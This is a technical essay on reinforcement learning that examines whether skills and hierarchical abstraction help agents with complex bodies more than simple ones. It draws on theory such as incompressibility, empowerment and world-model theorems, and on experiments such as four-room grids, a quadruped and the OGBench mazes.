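A simple agent that moves on a grid of 100 cells, with four moves and a task that takes 20 steps, can plan well without any skills. There are $4^{20}$ (about $10^{12}$) possible sequences of moves, but value iteration needs only about 8,000 updates (100 cells × 4 moves × 20 sweeps), because many sequences pass through the same cell and the best way on from there doesn't depend on how the agent arrived.

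The other agent is a robot arm with seven joints and three commands per joint: turn one way, turn the other way, or hold still. That makes $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible combinations of commands at each tick. At 20 ticks a second, a one-minute task takes 1,200 ticks, so there are about $10^{4008}$ possible sequences. If the arm has ten skills, such as "grasp the jug", and the task takes a sequence of six, there are only $10^6$ plans to consider. This contrast seems to favour the argument for complex bodies, since the grid agent hardly needs the abstraction that makes the arm's planning manageable.

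But the two cases differ in horizon as well as in body. Separating them gives these approximate numbers of sequences:

| | 20 steps | 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 actions | $10^{12}$ | $10^{722}$ |
| 2,187 actions | $10^{67}$ | $10^{4008}$ |

With $A$ actions and a horizon of $H$ steps, there are $A^H$ possible action sequences. The logarithm of this number is $H \log A$, which grows in proportion to the horizon but only logarithmically with the number of actions. Most of the difference between the grid and the arm comes from the length of the task, and a simple agent can have long tasks too.

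*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) shows that a task's length alone can make learning fail, even when the agent has only two actions. In the paper's "combination lock" experiment, the agent moves through a row of states, each with one correct action, and a wrong action sends it back to the start. Two versions of deep Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, were trained on recorded data that covered the whole lock. One adjusted each value estimate towards an estimate one step later, and the other looked 64 steps ahead. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step version deteriorated faster, because small errors accumulate as estimates build on other estimates. The experiment does not show that general knowledge would have helped, since the lock's code is random and nothing learned on one lock carries over to the next.

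The example is also unfair to the arm, because only the grid agent got a table of values. If each joint has 100 distinguishable positions, the arm has $100^7 = 10^{14}$ configurations, and value iteration would take about $3 \times 10^{20}$ updates. That is still impractical, and it ignores the speed of the joints and everything the arm might touch, but it is far less than $10^{4008}$. *The value of abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) describes different weak points for the two ways of planning. Imagining the future step by step becomes harder with every further step, which multiplies the number of plans, while sweeping through a table becomes harder as the number of states grows. Treating states that call for the same action as one can reduce both problems, and skills let each sweep carry information further.

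Finally, the figure of a million plans is based on the assumption that the ten skills exist and work, and that some sequence of six completes the task. Konidaris warns that an agent can easily divide the world into abstract states and then have no skill that reliably takes it from one to another. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) states conditions that rule this out. If options can carry out every step of the abstract model to within a small error, and the model never underestimates what the agent can achieve, then the best abstract plan is also nearly the best in the detailed world. However, the guarantee is weak for long tasks because the bound on the loss has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in its denominator, which multiplies the errors by 10,000 when the discount factor is 0.99.

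### When a new skill pays for itself

A new skill shortens solutions, but it also gives the agent one more thing to consider in every state. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, work out the balance for worlds without chance events, in which the agent has finitely many actions and gets a reward only at the goal. They define learning difficulty as

$$J_{\text{learn}} = |A| \cdot \mathbb{E}[d(s)]$$

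where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $d(s)$ the length of the shortest solution from state $s$, averaged over the starting states that matter. The reasoning is the same as for the 8,000 updates: the cost is states times actions times length, and skills leave the number of states alone.

With four actions and solutions of average length 20, the difficulty is 4 × 20, or 80. Adding one skill raises the number of actions to five, so the skill helps only if the average length falls below 16. A skill that reduces the average length to 17 makes learning harder, because 5 × 17 is 85.

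By the same calculation, a 2,188th action makes the arm's problem easier as soon as the average solution drops from 1,200 ticks to below about 1,199.5. In general, adding one skill to an agent with $n$ actions helps only if it shortens solutions by more than one part in $n+1$, which is a fifth for the grid agent and less than 0.05% for the arm. This supports the idea that skills suit complex bodies, but the grid agent can also meet its threshold easily. If one skill replaces ten steps of a 20-step solution, the length falls to 11 and the difficulty from 80 to 55.

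Before an agent can learn from success, it has to succeed once, and at first it acts more or less at random. Li and colleagues therefore define exploration difficulty as

$$J_{\text{explore}} = \mathbb{E}[-\log q(s)]$$

where $q(s)$ is the probability that random behaviour starting in $s$ reaches the goal. Suppose that exactly one sequence of 20 moves works. The chance of hitting on it is about one in 1.1 trillion. With the ten-step skill, the agent needs 11 correct choices out of five, and the chance rises to about one in 49 million. Exploration has become some 22,000 times easier, while learning difficulty has fallen by less than a third. Even the skill that only cuts the length to 17 improves the odds a little. Li and colleagues prove that there are worlds where skills make exploration easier and learning from existing experience harder, and they conclude that skills are better suited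 to exploration.

### Whether solutions share parts

How far skills can shorten solutions depends on how much the solutions have in common. Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call incompressibility. Leaving out a correction for marking where each solution ends, it is

$$\text{IC} \approx \frac{H(p)}{\mathbb{E}[d]\,\log |A|}$$

The numerator is the entropy of the starting states, $H(p)$, which is the average information needed to specify where the agent starts. The denominator is the information needed to write out a solution move by move. If no two states share a solution, each solution identifies its starting state, so no shorthand can make solutions shorter, on average, than $H(p)$. The ratio is near 1 when solutions look like random strings, with nothing to abbreviate, and near 0 when they contain a great deal of repetition.

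Their main theorem uses incompressibility to limit how much skills can help. For fixed sequences of moves, the simplest kind of skill, the ratio of learning difficulty with the skills to difficulty without them is at least the incompressibility times a penalty that grows with the number of skills. For an agent with four actions, every such sequence makes learning harder once incompressibility exceeds about 0.94. With 2,187 actions the threshold is about 0.9996, so a large action space again leaves more room for skills to help. Skills that respond to the situation can do better than fixed sequences. For example, "walk until you reach a wall" works in both short and long corridors.

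The researchers tested the theory in four small worlds. In each, they ran four learning algorithms on 32 sets of actions, one with only the ordinary moves and 31 with added sequences of moves, most of them random. A weighted average of the two kinds of difficulty predicted how much experience an algorithm needed fairly well. The correlations were mostly about 0.7 or more, though one algorithm's was only 0.40 on the 8-puzzle. The researchers chose the weights to give the best fit, which inflates these correlations. Badly chosen sequences can keep an agent from reaching its goal. In the cliff world, the agent has to walk from the bottom left corner to the bottom right without stepping off the edge. When the researchers drew sequences evenly from all four directions, several sets made the agent drift left or down, and it almost never reached the goal. They therefore drew moves to the right more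 often, but the experience needed still varied over seven orders of magnitude across sets.

They then used a program called LOVE to find more flexible skills for each world. The last column gives the amount of experience an agent needed with those skills, divided by the amount it needed without them.

| World | Primitive actions | Starting states | Incompressibility | Experience needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
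| Cliff world | 4 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.000007 |
| Grid with objects to collect | 5 | 59 | 0.15 | 0.00023 |
| 8-puzzle | 4 | 181,439 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 2×2×2 Rubik's cube | 3 | 3,674,159 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

These results cover only four worlds, and the last two differ by less than their margins of error. The fraction was set to 1 wherever skills failed to help, which hides any harm they may have done. The cliff world is also a special case because it has a single starting state, so one skill can contain the whole route. The second row is better evidence because the agent starts from 59 different states and uses five commands, and skills cut the experience it needed by a factor of several thousand.

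Whether skills are useful thus depends mainly on whether solutions share reusable parts, and an agent with four or five actions can meet that condition. A complex body increases the potential benefit, because it makes tasks longer and the added burden of each extra skill relatively smaller. It also almost guarantees some repetition. If a robot has to type a list of random digits, the list has no pattern to exploit, but every key press involves hundreds of similar motor commands. However, the skill the robot gains from this repetition, "press the key", is fairly low-level. General facts, such as that containers hold liquids, help only if the tasks have something in common, and that depends more on the world than on the number of joints.

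### Reusable parts in text and in mazes

*Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on small language models that act only by writing commands. The training method labels the steps of each successful attempt, with labels such as "explore" and "take", looks for short sequences that recur across attempts, and lowers the reward for successes that need many separate pieces. The tasks, all in text, were household chores in a simulated home, a cooking game and an arithmetic puzzle.

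| Percentage of tasks solved | Reward for success only | Penalty for length | Penalty for many separate pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores, unfamiliar scenes | 79.9 | 91.8 | 93.3 |
| Cooking game | 75.0 | 64.0 | 81.7 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | 68.5 | 77.0 | 80.4 |

On the chores, most of the improvement came from discouraging wasted steps. A plain penalty on length also does this, and the remaining gap is only two scenes out of 134. The cooking game is a much better test of whether reusable parts help beyond saving steps. Under the length penalty, models followed the cookbook literally and burned ingredients by cooking them again when they were already cooked. The models still chose every command, so the experiment doesn't show that they planned with skills. It does suggest that, even for an agent without a body, solutions built from reusable parts carry over better to new tasks.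 Xu and colleagues expect this advantage to fade where successful solutions have little in common.

The clearest recent mathematical result concerns mazes of similar rooms. Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, study an agent that learns how to cross a room and, at the same time, which exit to take next. For tasks that reward only reaching a goal, their upper bounds on the number of attempts are, apart from logarithmic factors,

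$$\text{without a hierarchy: } \frac{n\,S A\,h^2 H^2}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{with one: } \frac{S A\,h^2 H^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of rooms, $S$ the number of positions in a room, $A$ the number of actions, $h$ the steps per room, $H$ the number of rooms the agent passes through and $\varepsilon$ the shortfall it tolerates. The hierarchy removes the factor $n$, because what the agent learns in one room applies in all of them. The number of actions appears once in each formula and cancels out of the comparison, so the proportional saving is the same for four actions as for four thousand.

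These are upper bounds, and an agent without a hierarchy might do better than its bound, so Jonsson and colleagues also ran experiments in simple grid mazes with up to 324 rooms. The learner without a hierarchy became too slow to run beyond 100 rooms. For the learner with a hierarchy, the number of attempts grew only with the square root of the number of rooms, roughly in line with the distance across the maze.

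The result depends on strong assumptions. All rooms must work in the same way, and the agent must know from the start how the maze is divided into rooms. A nearly perfect way of crossing a room must also lead to nearly the same outcome as a perfect one. This last assumption can fail when, for example, one exit is worth 1 and another 0.99. An agent that takes the second exit has solved its local problem almost perfectly but may end up in the wrong part of the maze.

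### What skills cost

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* gives three requirements for a good abstraction. It should still allow near-optimal behaviour, take few resources to obtain, and reduce the time spent on planning or learning. The arm's ten skills clearly meet the last requirement, but the example doesn't show that they meet the other two.

An agent that can act only through its skills may lose good behaviour for ever. The cost appears in a theorem from 2017 by Ronan Fruit and Alessandro Lazaric, which *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) restates. It concerns regret, the reward an agent misses compared with the best possible policy:

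$$\text{Regret}(M, T) = \text{Regret}(M_\Omega, m) + T\,(V^*_M - V^*_{M_\Omega})$$

$M$ is the original problem, and $M_\Omega$ is the same problem with only the skills as actions. Over $T$ steps the agent chooses a skill $m$ times. The first term on the right is the reward lost while the agent learns which skills to choose, and it tends to be small because $m$ is much smaller than $T$. The second is the difference between the best results with and without the restriction to skills, and it grows with every step. Suppose an agent with skills loses 10,000 fewer units of reward while it learns but earns 0.01 less per step afterwards. Once it has taken more than a million of those later steps, it would have done better without the skills. Keeping the primitive actions alongside the skills removes this loss, but it also gives the agent more actions to choose from, which affects learning as Li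 and colleagues describe.

A survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), *Discovering Temporal Structure*, gives the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The robot doesn't have to learn the motor control, but the skill may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. An agent can also do worse because it commits to finishing a skill once it has started. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the harm this commitment does to how the agent acts from the harm it does to what the agent learns. In their experiments, agents made separate gains from changes to how they carried out their skills and changes to what they learned from.

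Finding good skills also takes a lot of computation. Jinnai and colleagues asked for the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of sweeps. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof shows that a fast method would also solve set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest groups that together include everybody. Even a good approximation is hard to compute when actions have uncertain outcomes. Their approximation methods take more computation than solving the original decision process, so they are useful for judging other methods rather than for planning. None of this depends on the agent's body, since the proof uses an ordinary shortest-path problem.

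Li and colleagues point out that most of the major successes of reinforcement learning, including superhuman play on Atari games and the discovery of faster ways to multiply matrices, did not use explicit skills. These drawbacks may help explain why. Konidaris sees only a narrow opportunity for skills to help with a single task, because before the task ends they have to save at least as much effort as it took to discover them. Skills are more promising when an agent can reuse them on later tasks, although it then has to guess which ones it will need. Discovering skills may be worthwhile for an agent that has four moves and faces a thousand similar mazes, but may not be for a robot arm that only ever fits one type of screw.

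## How much knowledge a small set of actions can use

Savings in planning and learning concern how an agent finds a good policy, but the argument for complex bodies can also be made about the policy itself. An agent with two possible actions, even if it knows everything, can only use that knowledge to choose between them. This is the strongest argument for premise 2, and it is partly right for a single decision.

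### The value of information

Decision theory puts a price on knowledge by comparing the same choice made after learning the relevant facts and before:

$$\text{value of information} = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\max_a U(a,f)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_f\left[U(a,f)\right]$$

Here $U(a,f)$ is the payoff of action $a$ when the facts are $f$. The first term is the average payoff of an agent that learns the facts and then takes the best action for them. The second is the highest average payoff an agent can get if it has to choose before learning the facts.

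Suppose an agent may pull one of two levers. One pays £10 and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. An agent that pulls blindly expects £5, while one that knows which lever pays gets £10, so the knowledge is worth £5. If the left lever is the good one nine times out of ten, an agent that knows only these odds pulls it and expects £9, so knowing which lever pays is worth only £1. Suppose instead that the left lever pays either £6 or £10 and the right one always pays £5. Knowing the left lever's next payout would let the agent predict its winnings, but the knowledge would be worth nothing because the agent should pull left in either case.

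Information has no value when one action is best whatever the facts. Premise 2 amounts to the claim that simple agents are usually in this position, but having few actions isn't enough to put them in it. The agent in the first case also had only two levers, and with a prize of £10 million the knowledge would have been worth £5 million. Extra actions can even make knowledge useless. If a third lever is added that always pays £10, the agent no longer needs to know anything about the other two.

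### The limit on one decision

A small action set limits how finely an agent can match its behaviour to its situation. In the 1950s the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated this as the law of requisite variety, which holds that an agent needs more varied responses to counteract more varied disturbances.

For example, a greenhouse might have a heater that can only be off or on, and that adds 20°C when on. The temperature outside is equally likely to be any multiple of 5 from 0 to 35°C, which makes eight possibilities. If the controller switches the heater on for the four coldest, the temperature inside will be 20, 25, 30 or 35°C. No rule can leave fewer than four possible temperatures, however much the controller knows about the weather, because one of the two settings has to serve at least four of the eight cases, and each of those ends at a different temperature.

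Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a general version that measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. Eight equally likely temperatures have an entropy of 3 bits and four have an entropy of 2. Their bound is

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

The left side is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves if it observes the system before acting. $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the most it could achieve without observing, and $I(X;C)$ is the information that its choice $C$ carries about the state $X$. The greenhouse controller reaches the bound because it removes one bit of uncertainty, could have removed none without observing, and its choice between on and off carries one bit about the state.

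Touchette and Lloyd's own example is a system in state 0 or 1, with a controller that can leave the state alone or flip it. The controller has to know the state to be sure of ending at 0. They point out that it would need no information if it had an action that, like the third lever, forced both states into the same state.

A choice among $A$ actions can carry at most $\log_2 A$ bits, so an agent can use at most that much information in one decision. An agent with four moves can use up to 2 bits. The robot arm with 2,187 combinations of joint commands can use up to about 11.1 bits, only five and a half times as much.

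Even for one decision, this limit applies only to the information in the choice, which can be far less than the knowledge needed to choose well. A jury returns one of two verdicts, so its decision carries at most one bit. But to reach the right verdict, jurors may need weeks of evidence and a general understanding of motives, fingerprints and unreliable witnesses. An agent with two actions may likewise need a lot of abstract knowledge if the better action depends on the situation in a complicated way.

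### Many decisions in a row

The bound covers a single action, although *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports analogous results for repeated ones. Over time an agent has far more room. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) treats a whole sequence of actions as one action at a higher level of decision-making. Choosing among the $A^T$ sequences of $T$ steps can use up to

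$$\log_2 A^T = T \log_2 A \text{ bits}$$

Planning over these same sequences takes a lot of computation. A keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar offers 27 actions, or about 4.75 bits per key press, so a page of 2,000 characters can carry up to about 9,500 bits. Many software agents act through this kind of interface. The robot arm would need about 43 seconds of movement, at 20 commands a second, to issue as many bits, and a keyboard with only two keys would need about 9,500 presses.

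This figure is an upper limit, and ordinary prose falls well below it because many letters are predictable from the ones before. Text can come close to the limit and still be useless, as a page of random letters does. The calculation shows that a small set of actions still lets an agent use plenty of knowledge in a long task, but it doesn't show that any particular knowledge helps.

### Outcomes that no sequence can reach

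Different sequences of actions matter only if they lead to different results. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire proposed a measure that takes this into account. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, define an agent's empowerment as

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

where $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent senses afterwards. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of sequence can reliably leave in its own later sensor reading. In a world without chance events it is simply the logarithm of the number of end states that the agent can reach and tell apart. If a hundred different actions all produce the same perceived result, it is zero.

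Their first example is an agent on an endless, empty grid that can step in four directions or stay put. After $n$ moves it can be on any of $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells. Five moves give 61 cells, or about 5.9 bits, although there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ sequences, which could in principle carry 11.6 bits. The rest is lost because many sequences end in the same place. Longer tasks make the loss much worse:

| 2,000 actions | Information in the choice of sequence | Information left in the result |
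|---|---|---|
| Walking on an empty grid, 5 actions | 4,644 bits | 23 bits |
| Typing on a page, 5 keys | 4,644 bits | 4,644 bits |
| Typing on a page, 27 keys | 9,510 bits | 9,510 bits |

As the premise suggests, a simple agent on an empty grid has little use for knowledge, however long it acts, because each step mostly overwrites the effect of earlier ones. The five-key typist has just as few actions, but it can use more knowledge because the page keeps the mark each key press leaves.

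Klyubin and colleagues added a box to their example world. If the box can't move, it gets in the way and slightly lowers the agent's empowerment nearby, to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and see where it is, empowerment after five moves rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 distinguishable results instead of 61. The agent has the same five actions in both cases. If it can push the box but not see it, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits.

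An agent is still limited to the outcomes that some sequence of its actions can reach. In a closed maze of 100 cells, an agent that senses only its position can never have more than $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, bits of empowerment, even with unlimited time. An agent that can only type text onto a page can't lift a cup. A more complex body can help by making new outcomes reachable. More joints don't guarantee this, because actions with the same effect may count as one, as Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv note in a companion paper titled *Empowerment*. A new tool or connection can also add outcomes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) begin an introduction, also titled *Empowerment*, by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew, and most people would say yes even with no bottle to open.

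Empowerment has two weaknesses as a measure of how much knowledge an agent can use. It doesn't count effects the agent never perceives, so a letter that changes a stranger's life adds nothing to the writer's empowerment if the stranger never replies. It also doesn't measure how valuable each outcome is. Empowerment is the same whether one of the 61 cells contains treasure or all are equally valuable, but knowing the way around is useless in the second case.

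### Scrambled labels on the same four moves

How much an agent has to know also depends on how its commands relate to their effects. Polani (2011) tested this in *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, using an 11-by-11 grid. The agent can start in any cell and has to reach a goal using four commands. In one version, "north" always moves it north. In the other, Polani shuffled the four labels separately in each cell and kept them fixed, so "north" might mean west in one cell and south in the next.

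The shortest routes stay the same, since every move is still available from every cell. Polani then calculated how much information the agent needs about its position per step to follow a shortest route, and how long a blind agent, which can't take its position into account, would take.

| | Average steps with a shortest route | Information needed per step | Average steps when blind |
|---|---|---|---|
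| Goal in the corner, consistent labels | 10.1 | 0.166 bits | 14.5 |
| Goal in the corner, scrambled labels | 10.1 | over 1.1 bits | over 222 |
| Goal in the centre, consistent labels | 5.5 | 1.17 bits | about 205 |

With consistent labels, a blind agent can reach a goal in the corner by choosing at random between north and east, because the walls stop it from going past. Knowing its position saves it only 4.4 steps on average. The same knowledge saves more than 210 steps with scrambled labels, and about 200 with the goal in the centre. The agent has four actions in every case, so we can infer very little from the number of actions about how much this knowledge helps.

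The result also complicates the idea that better bodies make knowledge more valuable. Riegler, Polani and Steuber (2021), in *Embodiment and Its Influence on Informational Costs of Decision Density*, call scrambled worlds "twisted" and consider an agent well embodied when its commands fit its world so that decisions take little information. Such a body replaces some of the knowledge the agent would otherwise need, but it can also make general knowledge possible. If "north" means the same everywhere, one fact about it covers all 121 cells, whereas an agent with scrambled labels has to learn what "north" does in each cell.

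Riegler and colleagues then gave the agent scripts, fixed sequences of moves that it carries out without looking. They compared four goals on a 5-by-5 grid, first with no penalty for making a decision and then with a penalty that forced the agent to use scripts and decide as rarely as possible.

| Goal, with consistent labels | Bits per decision, no charge | Bits per decision, with charge |
|---|---|---|
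| Any cell on the northern border | 0 | 0 |
| Any cell on the centre line | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One corner | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| The central cell | 1.28 | 2.14 |

For the northern border, information has no value because going north is best from every cell. For the corner and the central cell, scripts reduce the number of decisions but require more information for each one, because an agent that commits to several moves in advance has to know its starting position more exactly. The last figure is above the 2-bit limit for four actions, which is possible only because scripts give the agent more than four options.

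When the researchers scrambled the labels, agents needed more information on average for three of the goals. They needed less for the central cell, which consistent labels suit badly because agents need different moves to reach it from different sides. With scrambled labels, agents also used scripts less when nothing forced them to, except in worlds where the scrambling followed a regular pattern along every route to the goal, so that one script could incorporate it. The grids are small, and the agents have no memory and need to know only where they are, so the figures illustrate a principle but don't measure the value of knowing, for example, that containers hold liquids.

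### What an agent with many goals must know

All these examples give the agent one goal at a time. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must know if it can achieve many different goals. "World model" is a loose term, which, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, writers apply to anything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, the $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of a Markov decision process, which they write with a $P$. They prove that such a model is recoverable from the choices of any sufficiently capable agent, under these assumptions:

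- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe them fully.
- Its rules don't change over time, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent has at least two actions and does not choose at random.
- For every goal with up to $n$ successive subgoals, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

The error in the recovered model is then at most

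$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an agent always comes within 10% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 subgoals, an observer can use its choices to estimate a fifty-fifty probability to within about 0.075. The formula for this error bound doesn't include the number of actions.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a push opens a sticky door. The agent succeeds if it begins with action A and the door opens at most 30 times in its next 100 pushes, or if it begins with action B and the door opens more than 30 times. A capable agent's first action shows which result is more likely. The observer repeats the test with other thresholds to find where the agent switches actions, which gives an estimate of the probability that a push opens the door. The method needs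 only two actions, one for each bet.

Richens and colleagues also prove that this result does not hold for agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can be perfect at all of these goals even if no one could infer anything about the transition probabilities from its choices. The premise about simple agents is therefore partly true for single steps, but not when an agent has to combine steps to pursue many goals. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

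The theorem is partly a reply to Brooks, who held that a robot can use the world itself as its model. It doesn't apply to his can-collecting robot, which had only one task. The theorem also improves on Roger Conant and Ashby's older "good regulator" theorem, which people often cite as proof that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues object that the older theorem shows only that the controller's responses are not random, and that by its standard even a controller that always does the same thing would have a model.

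The new theorem proves that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that information to plan. It also concerns predictions about whatever states the theorist has chosen. If those states are detailed, such as exact joint positions, the agent must have predictive knowledge, but the theorem doesn't show that it must have abstractions.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The second extension depends on stating goals in terms of the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world at all. Cifuentes adds that the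 result might also fail if slow success counted for less than fast success, as it does in most practical tasks.

The assumption that every state is reachable also excludes the one limit that more time doesn't reduce, which is that an agent may be unable to reach some states. An agent with four moves can satisfy every condition of the theorem in a world without water, and its model will contain nothing about water.

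## Experiments that change the hierarchy, the viewpoint or the body of simulated agents

In a simulation, researchers can change one thing about an agent and leave the rest alone, which is rarely possible with an animal. They can take away its skills, move its camera or give it different legs, and see how well it learns the same task. Most of these experiments are four to eighteen years old and use tables of values or small neural networks trained from scratch. The main exceptions are a set of mazes from 2024, in which three different bodies are tested on the same layouts, and studies from 2025 and 2026 that use those mazes.

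### Doorway skills on a grid

*The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) tested skills on a grid of 104 cells divided into four rooms. The agent could step in four directions, but one step in five slipped sideways. It started in the top left room and got a reward only at a goal near the bottom right corner. Earlier researchers had used the same grid to demonstrate skills because going to a doorway is an obvious skill to use there.

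In the first experiment, three agents learned in the same way for 20 attempts. The first then continued unchanged. The second received four doorway skills and learned how to perform them through replay, which means learning again from stored experience. The third did the same amount of replay but received no skills. The second and third agents both improved sharply, by the same amount. Jong and colleagues concluded that many earlier papers may have credited skills with improvements that came from replay.

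Next they gave an agent perfect doorway skills from the start, and it learned more slowly than an agent with none. Until it first finds the goal, the agent acts at random. The goal is at least five steps from any doorway, and each skill takes the agent back to a doorway, so it needs at least five ordinary moves in a row to reach the goal. If it chooses evenly among its moves and skills, the chance of five in a row is about one in 28, and most of those sequences miss the goal. Li and colleagues showed that skills can do little without a certain kind of repetition across routes. Routes on this grid have that repetition because they share doorways, but the agent could use the skills in the wrong place. When the researchers withheld the skills for the first 20 attempts, or only in the room with the goal, the agent learned faster than one with no skills.

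A further test removed the random wandering. The agents began by assuming that every untried action was excellent, so they tried everything systematically. Skills then made no difference to how fast they learned, even when one skill led straight to the goal.

Skills worked well when they replaced the ordinary moves everywhere except in the last room. The agent then had far fewer situations to learn about, because outside that room it only made choices in doorways. But someone had to tell it which room was the exception. Jong and colleagues point out that an agent would normally have to explore the other three rooms to find this out, which would use up the time the skills were meant to save. They suggest that useful skills have to generalise from past experience, so that an agent that has explored several empty rooms learns to pass through the next one without exploring it. Their experiments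 couldn't test this because they had only one goal in one small world. The experiments do show that an agent with four moves can gain or lose a lot from the same four skills, depending on when and where it can use them.

### Why hierarchy helped a four-legged robot

A walking robot should be a better case for abstraction. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) used a simulated four-legged robot that moves by turning its joints. Its four tasks were to walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor, push a block out of its way, push a small block to a target, and push a small block through a maze to a target.

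Nachum and colleagues trained hierarchical agents with two levels. Every ten steps, a higher policy chose what to do next, and a lower policy then moved the joints. In the most successful version, the higher policy chose a nearby position to head for. Over ten million steps of training, these agents did well, while agents without a hierarchy made hardly any progress. This result seems to fit the argument for complex bodies. The researchers listed four possible reasons for it and tested them separately.

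| Possible benefit of hierarchy | Why it might help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training over longer stretches | Ten steps count as one, so information about reward travels back faster | Helps, but a simpler method gives the same benefit |
| Exploring over longer stretches | The robot sticks to one aim for a while instead of jittering on the spot | Helps, with or without a hierarchy |
| Training on meaningful actions | The value of "go two metres left" is easier to learn than the value of a turning force at one joint | Negligible |
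| Exploring with meaningful actions | Random destinations take the robot to more places than random joint commands | Helps, with or without a hierarchy |

The most informative test used a "shadow" agent, which had no hierarchy and controlled the joints directly at every step. It learned alongside a hierarchical agent, with 30% of its training data coming from that agent's experience and 70% from its own. The shadow agent should do about as well as the hierarchical one if hierarchy helps mainly by leading the robot to useful experience, and worse if meaningful actions make learning itself easier.

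It did about as well in three of the four tasks and slightly worse in the U-shaped corridor. To do this, it also needed multi-step rewards, meaning it added up the reward over three steps before correcting an estimate. An ordinary agent with multi-step rewards but without the borrowed experience still made almost no progress.

The researchers then tried to get good exploration without any hierarchy. In the first method, two ordinary agents took turns controlling the robot, one trying to earn reward and the other walking to random destinations. In the second, five agents that all pursued reward took turns at random. Each method matched the hierarchical agents in three of the four tasks. The first fell short when the robot had to push a block through a maze, and the second when the robot had to clear a block out of its way.

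So even a body with many joints didn't make a hierarchy indispensable. Abstraction still played a part, because a random destination is an abstract description, chosen by hand by the researchers, that leaves out what the legs are doing. The five agents that took turns managed without such destinations, at least in three tasks. Nachum and colleagues didn't test a simpler body, so the experiment doesn't show whether hierarchy helps a complex body *more*. They also didn't test whether what the robot learned in one task helped it in another, where general knowledge ought to be most useful.

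### Three bodies in the same mazes

Exploration can't be the whole explanation, because hierarchy also helps agents that never explore. Zhou and Kao's *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) studied agents that learn only from recordings of earlier movements. After training on recordings of a four-legged robot in a large maze, a standard non-hierarchical method reached 16% of its goals, while a hierarchical method using the same kind of value estimates reached 91%.

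Zhou and Kao found two reasons why the agent without hierarchy did worse. When the goal is far away, one leg movement hardly changes the robot's chance of reaching it, so the agent can't tell good movements from bad ones. It can if it judges each movement by progress toward a subgoal a few steps ahead. When the researchers gave the agent without hierarchy this clearer signal, its success rate rose to 55%. They traced the rest of the gap to the recordings, which contain many good examples of how to reach a nearby place but few of how to reach a distant one.

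The recordings came from *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built for this kind of learning. Its mazes come close to a direct test of the claim about complexity, since three bodies face the same layouts. The simplest is a point that slides in two dimensions. The others are a four-legged robot with eight degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, and a humanoid with 21. The table gives the percentage of goals that agents reached. The "plain" method and the hierarchical one use the same kind of value estimates. The third column gives the highest score among five methods without hierarchy, including the plain one. The last column gives the results for Zhou and Kao's method, which uses subgoals during training but produces a single policy with no hierarchy.

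| Body and maze | Plain method | Best of five without hierarchy | Hierarchical method | Subgoals in training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | 63 | 82 | 79 | 97 |
| Point, large | 45 | 86 | 58 | 85 |
| Point, giant | 0 | 68 | 46 | 68 |
| Four legs, medium | 72 | 95 | 96 | 97 |
| Four legs, large | 16 | 83 | 91 | 90 |
| Four legs, giant | 0 | 16 | 65 | 73 |
| Humanoid, medium | 24 | 60 | 89 | 88 |
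| Humanoid, large | 2 | 24 | 49 | 46 |
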